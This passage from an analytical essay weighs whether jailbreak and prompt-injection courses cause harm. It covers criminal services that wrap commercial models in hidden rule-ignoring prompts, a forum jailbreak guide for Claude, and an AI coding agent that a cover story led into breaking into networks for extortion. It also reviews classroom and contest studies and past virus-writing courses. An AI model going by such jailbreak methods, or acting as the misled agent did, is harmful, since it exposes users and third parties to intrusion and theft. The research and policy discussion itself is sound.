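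#### What a severity score leaves out

Resilient Cyber's article compares Anthropic's proposal with CVSS, the standard system for scoring the severity of software flaws from 0 to 10. Security teams spent years fixing flaws in order of their CVSS scores. Researchers later found that severity alone predicted risk about as well as picking flaws at random, because the scores didn't measure whether criminals were using a flaw. A newer system, EPSS, estimates the chance that someone will exploit a flaw within 30 days. A similar system for jailbreaks doesn't exist, but it would be very useful for judging courses. Teachers could use it to see which techniques criminals use and leave those out.

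Resilient Cyber also points out that the same jailbreak is far worse against an agent that controls a company's live systems than against a customer service chatbot. Anthropic's axes don't directly account for this difference. The article questions whether AI companies should own a scale that rates flaws in their own products, and would prefer that an independent security body run it. This seems right, because a company has an interest in calling a jailbreak minor. Anthropic did describe the Amazon finding as narrow, though it argued that weaker models could do the same things, which is what the capability axis is supposed to test.

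The Frontier Model Forum proposed its own version in November. *New framework grades AI jailbreaks* (Ferreira, 2026) describes a CVSS-style system that grades jailbreaks by capability gain, scope and ease of deployment, which correspond to the first three of Anthropic's axes. A rating based on those three alone would be the same whether a technique was secret or taught to thousands, unless the teaching also made it easier to use. A rating used to decide whether to publish a lesson should therefore also include discoverability.

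### What is known about real offenders

#### Kriminal

Kriminal is a website that sells AI "without guardrails" to criminals for $12.99 to $99 a month. It advertises openly, and search engines list it. ThreatDown's *How Grok unknowingly powers cybercrime* examined the site's code and found that Kriminal has no model of its own. It sends customers' requests to commercial models, mainly Grok, along with a hidden prompt to ignore their rules, and sells the answers. Customers can also buy files of personal information on a target for less than a dollar each.

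According to SecureWorld's *Uncensored AI Service Tied to Grok, Despite Its No-Jailbreak Claims* (2026), both the code and the tool's answers link Kriminal to Grok. The code also lists Claude but doesn't show how Kriminal gets access to it. ThreatDown sells security products and benefits when people worry about criminal AI, but its finding is easy to check because the company published the piece of code that names the suppliers.

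Kriminal claims more than 2,300 active users and 18,400 messages, or about eight messages per user. The cheapest paid plan includes about 200 messages a month. If the figures are real, most users tried it and lost interest. The figures could also be inflated, in which case the business is even smaller.

Such resale isn't new. The Record's *Researchers say cybercriminals are using jailbroken AI tools from Mistral and xAI* describes a tool, built the same way on Grok, that someone posted on a criminal forum in February 2025. Services like these make lessons less important because the customer needs no skill. A single skilled person could also do a lot of damage by packaging a jailbreak for others.

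ThreatDown doesn't report how Kriminal's operators learned to jailbreak, and nothing ties them to a course or an influencer. Their hidden prompt resembles prompts people were posting on forums in 2023, so they could easily have learned without a teacher.

#### Trim

The case of Trim, a Russian-speaking criminal who taught others, is better documented. Maor (2026), in *How One Threat Actor Turned Frontier AI Into an Offensive Platform*, reports that Trim joined a Russian-language crime forum on March 13, 2026, and posted a free, detailed guide to getting past the safeguards of Anthropic's Claude Opus. Mascellino (2026), in *Russian Hacker Turns Jailbroken Claude Into Pentest Platform*, dates the post to March 31. The guide named six techniques and suggested other models to try if Claude still refused. Trim told the forum that the guide was meant to earn trust, and another member replied with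 technical details that confirmed the methods.

On June 21 Trim came back with a tool that scans websites for weaknesses and uses Claude and GLM-5, a Chinese model, to analyse what it finds. Trim gave the first 50 testers free access and asked for partners to help make money from the tool. Some jailbreakers on social media follow much the same path.

The tool's power is harder to judge. It includes 14 scanning tools that aren't AI, and a criminal could use at least some of them without any jailbreak, so Claude may account for only a modest share of the uplift. Maor attaches "enormous" significance to Trim's use of a leaked Fable 5 system prompt because, in Maor's view, it shows attackers exactly which rules to get around. This seems exaggerated, since Anthropic publishes its system prompts and doesn't treat their disclosure as a security risk, and Fable 5's classifiers work separately from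 the prompt.

Maor doesn't say where Trim learned. Trim claimed "old experience" on arriving at the forum, which suggests practice rather than a beginners' class, but criminals have reasons to exaggerate. The forum members who read the guide are a clearer case of people learning to jailbreak from a popular post. It is unknown how many used it, or for what.

#### The extortion of 17 organisations

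In the most worrying case, a criminal with little technical skill used an AI coding agent in early 2025 to steal data from 17 organisations and extort them, all within a month (*Toward Risk Thresholds for AI-Enabled Cyber Threats*, 2026). The criminal gave the agent instructions and a cover story. The agent then scanned thousands of network entry points, broke into corporate networks and collected passwords.

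This undermines the assumption that people who need help can do only minor damage. In the invented example, the beginner did a tenth of the average damage or less. With a capable agent, a beginner could do as much damage as an expert, and the harm added by a lesson would rise accordingly. The jailbreak tax evidently didn't prevent the attacks either.

But the criminal needed only a cover story to mislead the agent, and people have been inventing cover stories for chatbots since 2022. No course or influencer appears in the account. The crimes also came about a year before OffSec and Hack The Box launched their AI certificates, though plenty of free material was already available. The agent's abilities accounted for the overwhelming majority of what the criminal gained.

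#### Finding out where offenders learned

Nobody has shown that any of these offenders learned from a public course or a well-known jailbreaker. This is only weak evidence that courses are harmless, because investigators study code, payments and forum posts, which rarely show how somebody learned a skill. A criminal who had taken an online class would also have no reason to mention it.

For more direct evidence, AI companies could search the records of accounts banned for misuse. The decorative divider in Pliny's prompts would be easy to search for because it is so distinctive. Teachers could put a similar mark in each template they hand out, and a company could then count how often those templates turn up in real crimes. The count would not include anyone who rewrote the template, as the better courses teach students to do.

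## Whether learning to attack makes people better defenders

People who teach jailbreaking and prompt injection usually argue that learning to attack AI systems makes people better at defending them. CrowdStrike's *Introducing "AI Unlocked"* (2026), for example, advertises a prompt injection game that puts security teams "in the attacker's seat" to help them understand the threat better.

The argument mixes up three possible benefits. Learners might build safer AI systems, ordinary users might become harder to fool, and the attacks learners invent might help developers improve their safeguards. The evidence is strongest for the third benefit, though it comes mostly from contests, not courses.

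### Classes and exercises in AI security

Studies of AI security classes have mostly measured how students feel. Heverin, in *Developing AI-Security Self-Efficacy Through Prompt Injection Research in a High School Classroom*, describes teaching 12 girls to get past the safeguards of several models. Heverin calls this prompt injection, but it was mostly jailbreaking. The girls' average confidence in carrying out such an attack rose from 1.08 to 4.75, apparently on a five-point scale. Their prompts also became more inventive, so they evidently learned something about attacking, but neither result shows that any of them could protect a chatbot.

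*Comparative Insights on Adversarial Machine Learning from Industry and Academia* (Kakkad, Chung and colleagues, 2026) reports on trials of two capture-the-flag exercises, in which players attack a practice system to obtain a hidden token. In the harder one, students fed bad training data to a bakery's chatbot until it mistook one product for another. Afterwards, more of them saw a connection between machine learning and security, but they agreed slightly less that such exercises are a good way to learn security. The students had answered a call for "security or CTF enthusiasts", so they probably liked these exercises more than most people would.

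Wen, Chinn and Bai (2026) taught defence directly, as they describe in *An Experience Report on Teaching Students to Evaluate AI Agent Skills*. Their students decided whether to install three add-ons for an AI agent. Each add-on had a harmless script but written instructions or settings that gave the agent a risky power, such as acting without asking the user first. Students wrote a recommendation, ran a security scanner and then revised their answer.

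| Study | People surveyed | Comparison group | Length of lessons | What it measured |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Heverin | 12 high school students | None | About six weeks | Confidence, reflections and examples of students' attacks |
| Kakkad and colleagues | 15 university students | None | One hour, including the survey | Attitudes to security, machine learning and the exercises |
| Wen and colleagues | 11 volunteers from two courses with 22 students | None | Two class sessions | Confidence and written answers |

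All three studies compared students' answers before the lessons with their answers soon afterwards, so they can't show how long any change lasted. They also had no comparison group, so they can't separate the effect of attacking a system from the effect of spending a few hours on the subject with an enthusiastic teacher.

Confidence is a poor measure of skill. Before their lesson, Wen and colleagues' students rated themselves highest, at 3.3 out of 5, on deciding what should happen before somebody installs an add-on. In class, though, students who found nothing wrong with an add-on's script tended to conclude that the whole add-on was safe. The rating rose to 4.4 after the lesson. The researchers didn't collect the students' worksheets as data, though these recorded decisions made before and after using the scanner and could have shown whether the students' judgement had also improved.

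Kakkad and colleagues also surveyed 12 professionals. Those with a background in security were more concerned about attacks on machine learning, while a background in machine learning made no statistically significant difference. This would fit the idea that security training teaches people to look for threats, but the result is fragile. For work experience, the p-value (the chance of seeing a link at least this strong if none existed) was 0.035 for security and 0.056 for machine learning. These values are close, though they fall on either side of the usual 0.05 cut-off. Being more concerned about attacks also doesn't necessarily lead developers to build safer products.

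### What people did after somebody broke their defences

The best evidence that people learn to defend comes from Tensor Trust, a game in which each player guarded a virtual bank account by writing instructions for a language model and tried to get past other players' models. Chen, Zheng and Zhu (2026), in *What Victims Take Away*, analysed 563,349 attack records from the game, covering June 2023 to February 2024. Players could read the full text of every attack on their own account, so each break-in showed them a prompt injection that worked.

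Account owners returned within a week after only 27% of break-ins. When they returned, they changed their defence within the week in 78% of cases and tried the attack on their own defence in 42%.

To find out whether the changes helped, Chen and colleagues looked at later attacks that were near copies of the successful one. They compared how often these worked against the account that had changed its defence and against other accounts over the same period:

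effect = (target after − target before) − (others after − others before)

In 218 cases that had later attacks both before and after the change, near copies worked against the target 54% of the time before it and 24% after it. Against other accounts, the figures were 30% and 28%. The effect was therefore

(24 − 54) − (28 − 30) = −28 percentage points

The study's main estimate is a fall of 24.5 points, with a 95% confidence interval from 13 to 36. It uses the 203 cases with complete data and gives more weight to the more precise ones.

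This is a large improvement, but the players were mostly fixing a weakness that somebody had just shown them. The benefit was also smaller when the study counted attacks that were less similar to the original, falling from 47 points for identical text to 38 for very close copies and 16.5 under the loosest definition of a near copy. These estimates come from different sets of break-ins, so the pattern is only suggestive. But if it continues, the benefit could be very small against a completely new kind of attack. The models were also old, mostly GPT-3.5, and players defended themselves mainly by rewording instructions, whereas a real developer can limit what an application is able to do.

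The same experience also spread attacks. In 45% of the cases where the owner returned, they used the attack on someone else within a week, which the game allowed. Almost all of this reuse came from people who were already attacking other players. Of the 3,244 players who attacked anyone, only six started with an attack that had been used on them. This is mildly reassuring about teaching people who have no interest in attacking, but people who pay for a hacking course presumably are interested.

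Chen and colleagues suggest testing whether security tools should describe an attack's technique to its target without showing the attack's full text. Teachers could test this too. If students repair their applications just as well after reading a description, teachers would have little reason to give them a working prompt.

A working attack also seems easier to borrow than a good defence. *A Data Investigation* looks at a class assignment in which students who copied attacks more than doubled their success rate, while copying a defence gave only a small advantage. The students who copied may have differed from those who didn't. Still, people can evidently attack a chatbot successfully without understanding much about why the attack works, which is a reason not to treat a high score in an attack exercise as evidence of defensive skill.

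### Ordinary users and the phishing trial

Most people who use AI agents will never build one, so lessons would help them mainly by making them harder to fool. A large experiment tested training against a similar problem, phishing, in which a criminal's email tricks someone into clicking a link or giving away a password. *Understanding the Efficacy of Phishing Training in Practice*, by Ho, Mirian and colleagues, studied 19,789 employees of UC San Diego Health, a large hospital system, over eight months of simulated attacks in 2023.

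The hospital system sent each employee a fake phishing email about once a month and randomly assigned everyone to one of five groups. In four groups, employees who clicked the link saw either a page of training advice or an interactive training exercise. In the control group, employees who clicked saw only an error message.

Training lowered the average rate at which employees clicked on a fake email by 1.7 percentage points, or about 17 fewer clicks per 1,000 employees. After adjustment for differences such as which emails people had received, trained employees' odds of clicking were 9.5% lower. The content of the email mattered far more. Fewer than 2% of employees fell for a message about an Outlook password, but 30.8% fell for one about the vacation policy. By the end, 56% of employees had clicked at least once. A separate annual security course made no detectable difference, however recently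 people had taken it.

More than half of the training sessions ended within ten seconds, and employees completed only 24% of them. Employees who completed an interactive exercise had 19% lower odds of failing a later test than those who received one but didn't complete it. The exercise may have taught them something, or careful people may be more likely to finish exercises. Employees who completed more of the static pages did worse, perhaps partly because only people who kept clicking had the chance to complete several.

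A course in attacking AI might do better than this because its students choose to be there, and many spend hours on interactive practice. Ho and colleagues note that laboratory studies with volunteers, who often spend several minutes on the material, have generally found larger benefits than trials in real workplaces. But if a company required all its staff to take such a course, they would be more like the hospital's employees than the volunteers. The benefits may also fade quickly. In earlier studies that the paper reviews, performance returned to its old level within five months of training, and in one case within a month.

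A more basic reason to doubt that the benefit carries over is that a prompt injection can be invisible to the user, whereas someone who receives a phishing email can at least examine the sender and the link. In *When AI Is Fooled*, Milani, Franzoni and colleagues (2025) tested how six language models graded real student assignments with and without hidden instructions asking for a better grade. A student can hide such an instruction from the teacher in text that the AI still reads. Instructions can be hidden the same way on a web page that an agent visits, and reading the page more carefully won't help the user.

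Users can still decide which add-ons to install, how much access to give an agent and whether to approve its requests. People can learn to make these decisions better, and the exercise by Wen and colleagues resembles them much more closely than a lesson in writing jailbreaks does. Reviewing an agent's requests is somewhat like spotting phishing, because a busy person has to notice that one request among many is wrong. The hospital trial suggests that training alone won't make people very good at this.

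Attack games might at least make people more careful about what they tell a chatbot. *Cracking Aegis* (Fu, Lu and colleagues, 2025) describes a game in which 22 players impersonated a scientist to get secrets out of an AI guard. In interviews afterwards, players connected the game to real phishing and impersonation, and said they intended to share less personal information with AI systems. The interviews measured intentions, which people often fail to act on.

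*Content, Nudges and Incentives* (2024), a study of simulated phishing emails at work, found that training could also backfire by causing misunderstandings and overconfidence, and that offering rewards didn't help. Similarly, someone who has beaten ten practice chatbots might feel able to spot a malicious web page, even when the malicious instructions are invisible to people.

Technical controls can protect even people who pay no attention. HealthTech's *Out Phishing* (2025) reports that UC San Diego Health receives about 30 million emails a month and that its filter blocks half of them. Even a filter that worked 99.9% of the time could let through about 15,000 potentially malicious messages, so employees still have to catch some themselves. They are much less able to catch hidden injections.

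### What developers get from learners' attacks

Learners can also help defenders without becoming defenders themselves, if developers get to see their attacks. The first HackAPrompt contest, in 2023, produced one of the largest public collections of attacks. *Ignore This Title and HackAPrompt* (Schulhoff, Pinto and colleagues, 2023) reports that more than 2,800 people from over 50 countries competed for $37,500 in prizes. In ten challenges, they tried to make a model print a harmless phrase or reveal a hidden key, so a computer could check the results and nobody had to produce anything dangerous.

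Contestants wrote more than 600,000 prompts. About 560,000 came from a practice page, where 7.7% worked. The other 42,000 were submitted for scoring, and 83.2% of those worked. Developers can use the submitted prompts to test safeguards. The failed attempts may also be useful, because they show how people search for an attack and what a company might see in its logs before one succeeds. The contest also revealed a technique new to the organisers, in which a very long input leaves the model little room to add anything after the target phrase.

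The organisers released the prompts to the public, and Learn Prompting (2023) describes how they sorted the attacks into 29 techniques, which its courses now teach. *Dataset and Lessons Learned from the 2024 SaTML LLM Capture-the-Flag Competition* (2024), which reports on a similar contest held the following year, describes HackAPrompt as the only earlier competition about the security risks of prompt injection. In *Announcing HackAPrompt 1.0*, Schulhoff advertised a second contest with $500,000 in prizes. The data has therefore been useful to teachers and later researchers. To show that the data made a product safer, a developer would have to compare a safeguard built with it to one built without it.

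Large numbers of prompts are now easy to collect. *The Silver Key*, a talk at the 2026 BSidesKC security conference, describes a game in which hundreds of players submitted nearly 300,000 prompts in a month. But many such prompts are variations on each other. Chen and colleagues grouped 271,378 different texts from Tensor Trust into 121,226 families of near copies, using a definition of "near copy" so strict that many edited versions of one attack counted as separate families.

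Automated tools can also generate attacks. In 2024, PromptFuzz's developers entered Tensor Trust with ten prompts their tool had generated. *PROMPTFUZZ* (2024) reports that they ranked seventh out of more than 4,000 accounts after two hours. OpenAI's automated attacker has since outdone human testers in some ways.

Even so, AI companies keep paying people to attack their models, as they did in Gray Swan's 2026 contest. Anthropic responded to the Amazon researchers' technique with a new classifier, a clear case of an outsider's attack leading to a better safeguard. In the 2025 test of published defences, attackers from the HackAPrompt community showed developers that they had been relying on misleading results.

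But none of those people were typical beginners. Amazon's researchers do this for a living, and the attackers in the 2025 test were competing in a community with years of practice. Beginners may occasionally find something experts overlook, as the success of Gray Swan's lawyer suggests, but nobody knows how often.

A course also usually gives developers much less attack data than a contest does. A contest's sponsor can receive every attempt, but McCarthy's students practise on McCarthy's own bot, so OpenAI and Anthropic learn nothing from them unless somebody passes the results on. The value of attack data is therefore a good argument for contests and for lessons that require students to report flaws, but not for selling jailbreaking courses in general.

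### Whether defenders need to know how to attack

The main objection to teaching defence through attack is that security depends mostly on limiting what a manipulated model can do, and people can learn to do that without jailbreaking a chatbot. For example, if an email assistant can't send anything without the user's approval, a hidden instruction to forward a sales report will fail unless the user approves it. The developer can add this safeguard without knowing how to write such an instruction.

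The objection is strong because better models haven't removed the need for such limits. *PIArena* (2026), which introduces a platform for testing injections, reports that attacks still often succeeded against GPT-5, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Gemini 3 Pro. A course that spends most of its time on attacks and about a tenth on defence seems poorly designed for people who build applications on models like these.

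Supporters of attack training reply that designers underestimate attacks they have never tried. They are partly right. The HackAPrompt organisers wrote their challenges using the best practices of the time and believed them to be robust, but contestants solved nine of the ten within a few days. Nobody solved the last one, which allowed only emojis. Some attacks also get around obvious limits, such as taking away an agent's power to send email. *PIArena* points out that if an agent's job is to answer a question from a document, an attacker can put false information in the document. Many defences fail here because the attacker wants the agent to do the same task it was already doing. A designer who has tried this attack is probably more likely to plan for it.

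But the HackAPrompt example supports attack training less than it seems to. The organisers knew far more about the subject than most developers and had attacked their own challenges before the contest. They still misjudged how well the challenges would resist attack, and found out only when thousands of strangers took part. This suggests that a company should ask skilled outsiders to test its product, not that every designer should learn to attack. A small company that can't afford outside testers has more reason to train its own staff.

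Some lessons connect an attack to the design mistake behind it. In the course described in *A Generative Security Application Engineering Curriculum* (2025), students plant an instruction in a document that an AI agent will read. The agent then runs a command it shouldn't, because one of its tools is insecurely designed. A student who sees this knows that the tool needs fixing and that a more strongly worded prompt won't be enough. The Tensor Trust players also improved after seeing an attack succeed against their own defence. So an hour attacking your own application, then several hours repairing it, would probably teach more about defence than a day of breaking other people's chatbots.

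### A study that could settle the question

To find out, researchers could recruit several hundred developers who have built AI applications but have never studied AI security, and randomly assign them to four groups:

- **Attack:** a typical course in jailbreaking and prompt injection.
- **Design:** the same number of hours on permissions, approvals and other ways to limit damage.
- **Attack and repair:** the same number of hours spent attacking and fixing their own application.
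- **No lessons:** nothing until the study is over.

Two weeks after the lessons, everyone would build the same email assistant, with the same tools and the same deadline. Skilled attackers who didn't know which group a developer belonged to would then spend a fixed amount of time attacking each assistant, using techniques from the lessons and new ones. The researchers would count how many assistants leaked data or took an action the user hadn't authorised. They would also check that each one could handle ordinary email, since an assistant that does nothing would otherwise score perfectly.

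Comparisons between ways of teaching security are practical in ordinary classes. *Towards Personalizing Secure Programming Education with LLM-Injected Vulnerabilities* (2026) describes one that compared textbook-style examples with flaws that an AI inserted into code. The number of people needed is the harder problem. For each group it is roughly

n = 7.84 × [p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)] ÷ (p₁ − p₂)²

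where p₁ and p₂ are the shares of assistants that attackers break in the two groups being compared. The 7.84 gives the study an 80% chance of detecting a real difference at the usual 5% significance level. If attackers broke 60% of the assistants in one group and 40% in another, the study would need about 95 people per group, or 380 in total. If the lessons only reduced the figure from 60% to 55%, it would need about 1,530 per group. A class of 12 or 15 students could therefore miss even a large benefit. Automated attackers could do much of the testing, which would make a study of several hundred people more affordable.

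The researchers should test everyone again six months later with a different application, because the benefits of security training can fade. They should also ask developers how secure they think their assistants are. If the most confident developers don't build the safest assistants, surveys like those in existing studies would be nearly useless for judging a course.

Ordinary users would need a separate trial, closer to the one at UC San Diego Health. Researchers could give employees a practice agent that sometimes encounters a hidden injection and asks permission to take a simulated harmful action, then compare how often trained and untrained employees approve the request. To measure how useful learners' attacks are to developers, a company could train one copy of a safeguard on those attacks and another on the same number of machine-generated attacks, then have new attackers test both.

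The comparison between the attack and design groups matters most for course sellers, because almost any sensible security lesson might beat no lesson. If developers who had studied only design built equally safe assistants, it would be hard to justify teaching most developers to attack, since attack lessons can also help people who want to do harm.

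## What happened when universities and companies taught hacking

Universities argued about whether to teach attacks long before anyone sold lessons in jailbreaking. The dispute began with computer viruses and later spread to hacking in general. A few teachers also kept records of how their students behaved afterwards, but no seller of AI courses seems to have published any.

### The University of Calgary's virus-writing course

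In May 2003 the University of Calgary announced a course in which students would write viruses, worms and Trojan horses. John Aycock, an assistant professor of computer science, would teach it to fourth-year students that autumn, and IT World Canada reported an expected enrolment of 16. Aycock believed that professionals who stop viruses should also be able to write them. *School without thought* (2003), an article in the antivirus trade magazine Virus Bulletin, dismissed the course as badly misguided security education.

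Help Net Security's *AVIEN Reaction on Computer Viruses University Course* reprints a statement asking the university to reconsider. Most members of AVIEN and AVIEWS, two networks of antivirus professionals, endorsed it. They compared themselves to doctors, who don't create new viruses to understand existing ones. They argued that students could dissect viruses already in circulation, or write a harmless program that shows how an infection gets in but can't copy itself. They also worried that students would think the university approved of virus writing, and that an escaped virus would damage the university's reputation. They offered to help Aycock plan a different course.

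Jan Hruska, joint chief executive of the antivirus company Sophos, told students in Help Net Security's *Sophos CEO Says* that Sophos would reject any applicant who had written a virus, because writing viruses takes very different skills from writing good antivirus software. eWeek's *Virus Writing Course Stirs Controversy* quotes a supporter, Doug Dagworthy, who managed research and development at a small computing company. He argued that real virus writers already had all the tools they needed, and that most people who take formal classes don't plan to do harm.

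Calgary refused to drop the course, Times Higher Education reported that June. *Creating a Secure Computer Virus Laboratory* (Aycock and Barker, 2004) describes how the university tried to make the course safe. Students spent about a tenth of the course on law and another tenth on ethics before they could enter the lab. They also had to sign an agreement written by the university's lawyers. Anyone who refused could switch to another computer science course without penalty.

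The lab was a brick-walled room with one door and no outside network connection. Nobody could carry a phone, disk or laptop past a line of coloured tape on the floor, and Aycock made a point of removing his own phone in front of students. Students ran their code inside a virtual machine, a simulated computer that keeps a program away from the real one. They worked in pairs, and a computer wouldn't unlock until both partners had logged in, so misusing it would take an accomplice. Every virus had to include a mechanism to stop it from working outside the lab or after December 2003. When the course ended, staff wiped the disks to a standard set by the Canadian police.

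These precautions were much stricter than any that the sellers of AI courses describe. Calgary spent about a fifth of its course on law and ethics, while Learn Prompting, TCM Security and *Attacking AI* spend at most 8% of theirs on law, ethics and reporting flaws. The lab could contain the code, but Aycock and Barker admit that no technical measure can stop a student from working on viruses somewhere else. They also hadn't measured whether the agreement, the ethics lessons or the pairing of students made any difference.

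The outbreak that critics feared doesn't seem to have happened. Ford and Allen (2008), in *Malware teaching considered harmful?*, knew of no immediate damage from Aycock's classes or students. Their report carries some weight because they taught a course on malicious software at the Florida Institute of Technology and thought virus-writing classes weren't worth the trouble. They also reported that many antivirus researchers had since met Aycock at conferences and found him reasonable.

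In 2005 Calgary announced that it would add spam and spyware to the course, according to Virus Bulletin's *University of Calgary teaches spam*. The industry was friendlier this time. In EDUCAUSE's *University Offers Spam and Spyware Writing Course*, the head of SurfControl, a filtering company, says the company would rather hire an engineer who already knows how such programs work. George Ledin later taught a course on viruses and worms at Sonoma State University in California. Schneier reports in *Teaching Viruses and Worms* that no new malware got out, though no student there wrote a virus as a class project.

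This record is reassuring about accidents, but it says much less about deliberate misuse because the classes were so small. If a share p of students would go on to misuse what they learned, the chance of a class of n students without a single culprit is

(1 − p)ⁿ

If each of 16 students had a one-in-six chance of misusing the lessons, the class would still have about a 5% chance of a clean record. A clean record from one class therefore can't rule out a misuse rate that high. A student who wrote a virus at home a year later might also never have been caught.

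### The arguments over teaching students to attack

Ledin argued for such courses in a 2005 essay in Communications of the ACM, a magazine for computer scientists. Ledin wrote that biology and chemistry students handle dangerous organisms and substances under supervision, so computer science students should be able to test viruses in a safe environment. Opponents compared a virus-writing course to a chemistry class in making petrol bombs.

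Neither comparison settles much. As the critics pointed out, biology students don't usually have to build a new virus to study a deadly one. A class in making petrol bombs wouldn't teach anyone to put out fires, but Ledin wanted students to learn to recognise, analyse and remove malicious programs as well as write them.

Ford and Allen answered that students have to understand a virus to defend against it but don't have to write one. Their students signed a statement promising not to write viruses, and instead wrote harmless programs that behaved like one part of a virus, such as the part that hides it from the user. The students did well in exams, and the university had no reported incidents. Ford and Allen still conceded that writing a real virus would excite students, who would probably learn more as a result, but the two knew of no study that had measured this.

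Mink and Greifeneder taught one group of students through attack and another through defence, then tested both. The students who learned through attack understood information security better, according to the summary in *Incorporating Hacking Projects in Computer and Information Security Education* (Alashwali, 2014). This is stronger evidence for attack training than surveys of students' confidence, because the study had a comparison group and a test. It doesn't show that those students would build safer software.

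Ford and Allen also noticed that virus-writing courses got a lot of publicity while their own got almost none. Because universities value publicity, Ford and Allen expected other universities to copy the virus-writing courses even if the educational benefit was trivial. Lessons in jailbreaking also attract more publicity than lessons in defence.

Other teachers worried more that students might break rules by accident. *Is it Safe?* points out that ordinary course tools, such as password crackers, can violate a university's own network policy, so computer science departments need to isolate the students who use them. In *Teaching students to hack*, Logan and Clarkson (2005) argued that students should practise attacks only under supervision because most of them don't know what the policy says. This summary of their argument comes from Hynninen's 2023 study, *Student Perceptions of Ethics in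 Cybersecurity Education*.

Hynninen cites several writers, including Pashel in a 2006 paper, who want universities to teach hacking, partly because students can't easily learn the practical skills on their own. This is hard to reconcile with Dagworthy's argument that a course adds little danger because criminals can already get everything they need. If the skills are hard to learn without a teacher, a course gives a malicious student something they would otherwise struggle to get. Supporters can't fully rely on both claims at once, although they could say that criminals find each other's tools easily and honest students don't. People who sell jailbreaking lessons have the same problem when they describe the material as both freely available and worth paying for.

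Hynninen also writes that Pike (2013) "states point-blank" that hacking draws students towards crime. In the abstract, Pike says only that "some believe" this. Supporters of these courses usually reply that ethics lessons prepare students to behave well. Pike also looked outside the classroom for ways to reduce the risk, which makes sense if students' later behaviour depends on more than lectures.

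### What students did after the lessons

*Hands-on lab exercises implementation of DoS and MiM attacks* (Trabelsi, 2011) describes Zouheir Trabelsi's classes at United Arab Emirates University, where students practised redirecting or blocking other computers' traffic on an isolated lab network. Their performance in the course improved. But each time a class practised the attacks, the number of malicious packets that students' laptops sent over the real university network rose considerably.

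Trabelsi and Ibrahim then studied lessons on denial of service, which means making a computer or network unusable, often by flooding it with traffic. Their paper, *Teaching ethical hacking in information security curriculum* (2013), covers three such attacks. According to Alashwali's report of the survey results, about 85% of students said the exercises helped them understand the theory, and about 85% said they had tried the attack outside the lab. Each semester, the university's intrusion detection system, which looks for signs of an attack in network traffic, detected considerably more of these attacks after students had learned the technique.

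The survey figure probably overstates the harm, because a student can try the technique outside the lab without hurting anyone, for example by attacking a second laptop at home. The network records are stronger evidence, because other people were using the network and the increase happened repeatedly. But they don't show whether anybody lost work or data, or how many students were responsible, since a single laptop can send thousands of packets.

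Trabelsi kept teaching attacks. In *Using network packet generators and snort rules*, Trabelsi and Alketbi (2013) taught four denial-of-service attacks along with a way to detect them. They again found that students performed better, but that teaching attacks raised a "major ethical concern". *Ethical hacking in information security curricula* (2016), by Trabelsi and McCoey, recommends teaching attack and defence together and lists steps to reduce misconduct. The problem evidently remains, since a more recent paper from the same university, *Teaching DNS spoofing attack using a hands-on cybersecurity approach*, describes another exercise that improved students' performance and raised "significant ethical issues".

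Alashwali's 39 students, all women at King Abdulaziz University in Saudi Arabia, worked in small groups, and nearly every group carried out a known attack. They learned about the country's cybercrime law and signed a pledge to use only isolated networks and their own accounts, or accounts whose owners had agreed. At the end, Alashwali asked them in an anonymous survey whether they agreed that they might use their new skills to cause damage or loss, for example by stealing money or passwords. Thirty disagreed, four were neutral and five agreed.

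Five out of 39 is about 13%, which is alarming if the answers were sincere. With so few students, the 95% confidence interval runs from about 6% to 27%, even if they were a random sample of a larger group. But a satisfied student would agree with all six of the preceding statements, so one or two of the five may have kept ticking the same column. Others may have meant only that they couldn't promise not to do harm. When Alashwali asked what would stop them, 35 of the 38 who answered chose religion, 31 chose ethics, 22 chose the lack of any incentive and only 18 chose fear of the law. If that is typical, a lecture on criminal penalties may not be the best way to discourage misuse.

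Hynninen's findings look much better. Over four years, students at a Finnish university of applied sciences learned to crack passwords, build phishing sites and create ransomware, among other things. In a final assignment, 110 of them wrote about what they had learned. Hynninen judged that 106 described their skills in an ethically sound way and that the other four only described learning to use a tool.

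This is weak evidence about behaviour. The students submitted the assignment to their teacher, who also classified all the answers, and they were unlikely to admit to a crime in homework. Hynninen acknowledges that they may have written what they thought a teacher wanted to hear. The study may be more useful as evidence about how to teach ethics. In the last year of the study, Hynninen added short questions to the weekly exercises about legal and illegal uses of each tool. The share of students who mentioned ethics in the final assignment rose from 68% to 88%, though this compares only 28 students with 24.

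Hynninen also calls warnings about the dangers of teaching hacking "mostly anecdotal". That seems hasty, because Hynninen cites Trabelsi and Ibrahim's paper in support of teaching attacks but doesn't mention the 85% of students who used the attack outside the lab.

Most of these students were probably curious rather than malicious, and a university can give them something they are allowed to attack. In one exercise that Hynninen describes, students had to break into offices and steal staff laptops. Garcia and Straub (2026) describe Hack NDSU, an event that let students probe and attack North Dakota State University's live campus network while professionals supervised. Calgary had allowed far less, cutting every network connection to its lab. It would be useful to know whether unauthorised attacks fall after an event like Hack NDSU or rise, as they did after Trabelsi's classes.

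### How hacking certificates became respectable

EC-Council launched its Certified Ethical Hacker certificate in 2003, the year of the Calgary dispute. OffSec's OSCP followed later in the decade. In its practical exam, candidates have about 24 hours to break into practice machines, then write a report. Both certificates teach people to attack computer systems, yet many employers came to treat them as ordinary professional qualifications.

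The main reason is probably that this kind of hacking had customers. In a penetration test, a company gives someone written permission to break into its systems and pays them to report how they did it. The payment card industry's security standard requires many businesses to arrange such tests every year. In 2010 the US Defense Department added the Certified Ethical Hacker certificate to its approved qualifications for some of the staff who defend its networks. Virus writing never had a comparable market. Ledin had complained, in a passage that Schneier quotes, that companies were hiring convicted hackers as consultants because universities had failed to train their own students, and certificates gave those companies other people to hire.

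Codes of conduct also helped. EC-Council's code requires certificate holders to test only legally and with authorisation, and to stay away from malicious hackers. This reassures employers, and EC-Council can revoke the certificate of anyone who breaks the rules. But losing the certificate is only a threat to people who need it for a job.

Nobody seems to have shown whether this trade increased or reduced crime. Certificates and cybercrime have both grown since 2003, but so has almost everything else people do online, so the trend doesn't show whether one affected the other. To find out, researchers would need to compare the criminal records, years later, of people who took a hacking course and similar people who applied but didn't get a place. Those records would still leave out unsolved crimes, and they might undercount crimes by graduates in particular if a good course made them harder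 to catch.

The benefits are just as hard to count. Penetration testers find flaws that criminals might otherwise have used, but no one knows how many attacks this has prevented. Well-paid legal work may also keep some skilled people out of crime. Employer demand is a good sign because it shows that companies find the skills useful, but a company pays for its own security and has no reason to care whether the same course also trained someone who attacks other companies.

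### YouTube's rule against hacking lessons

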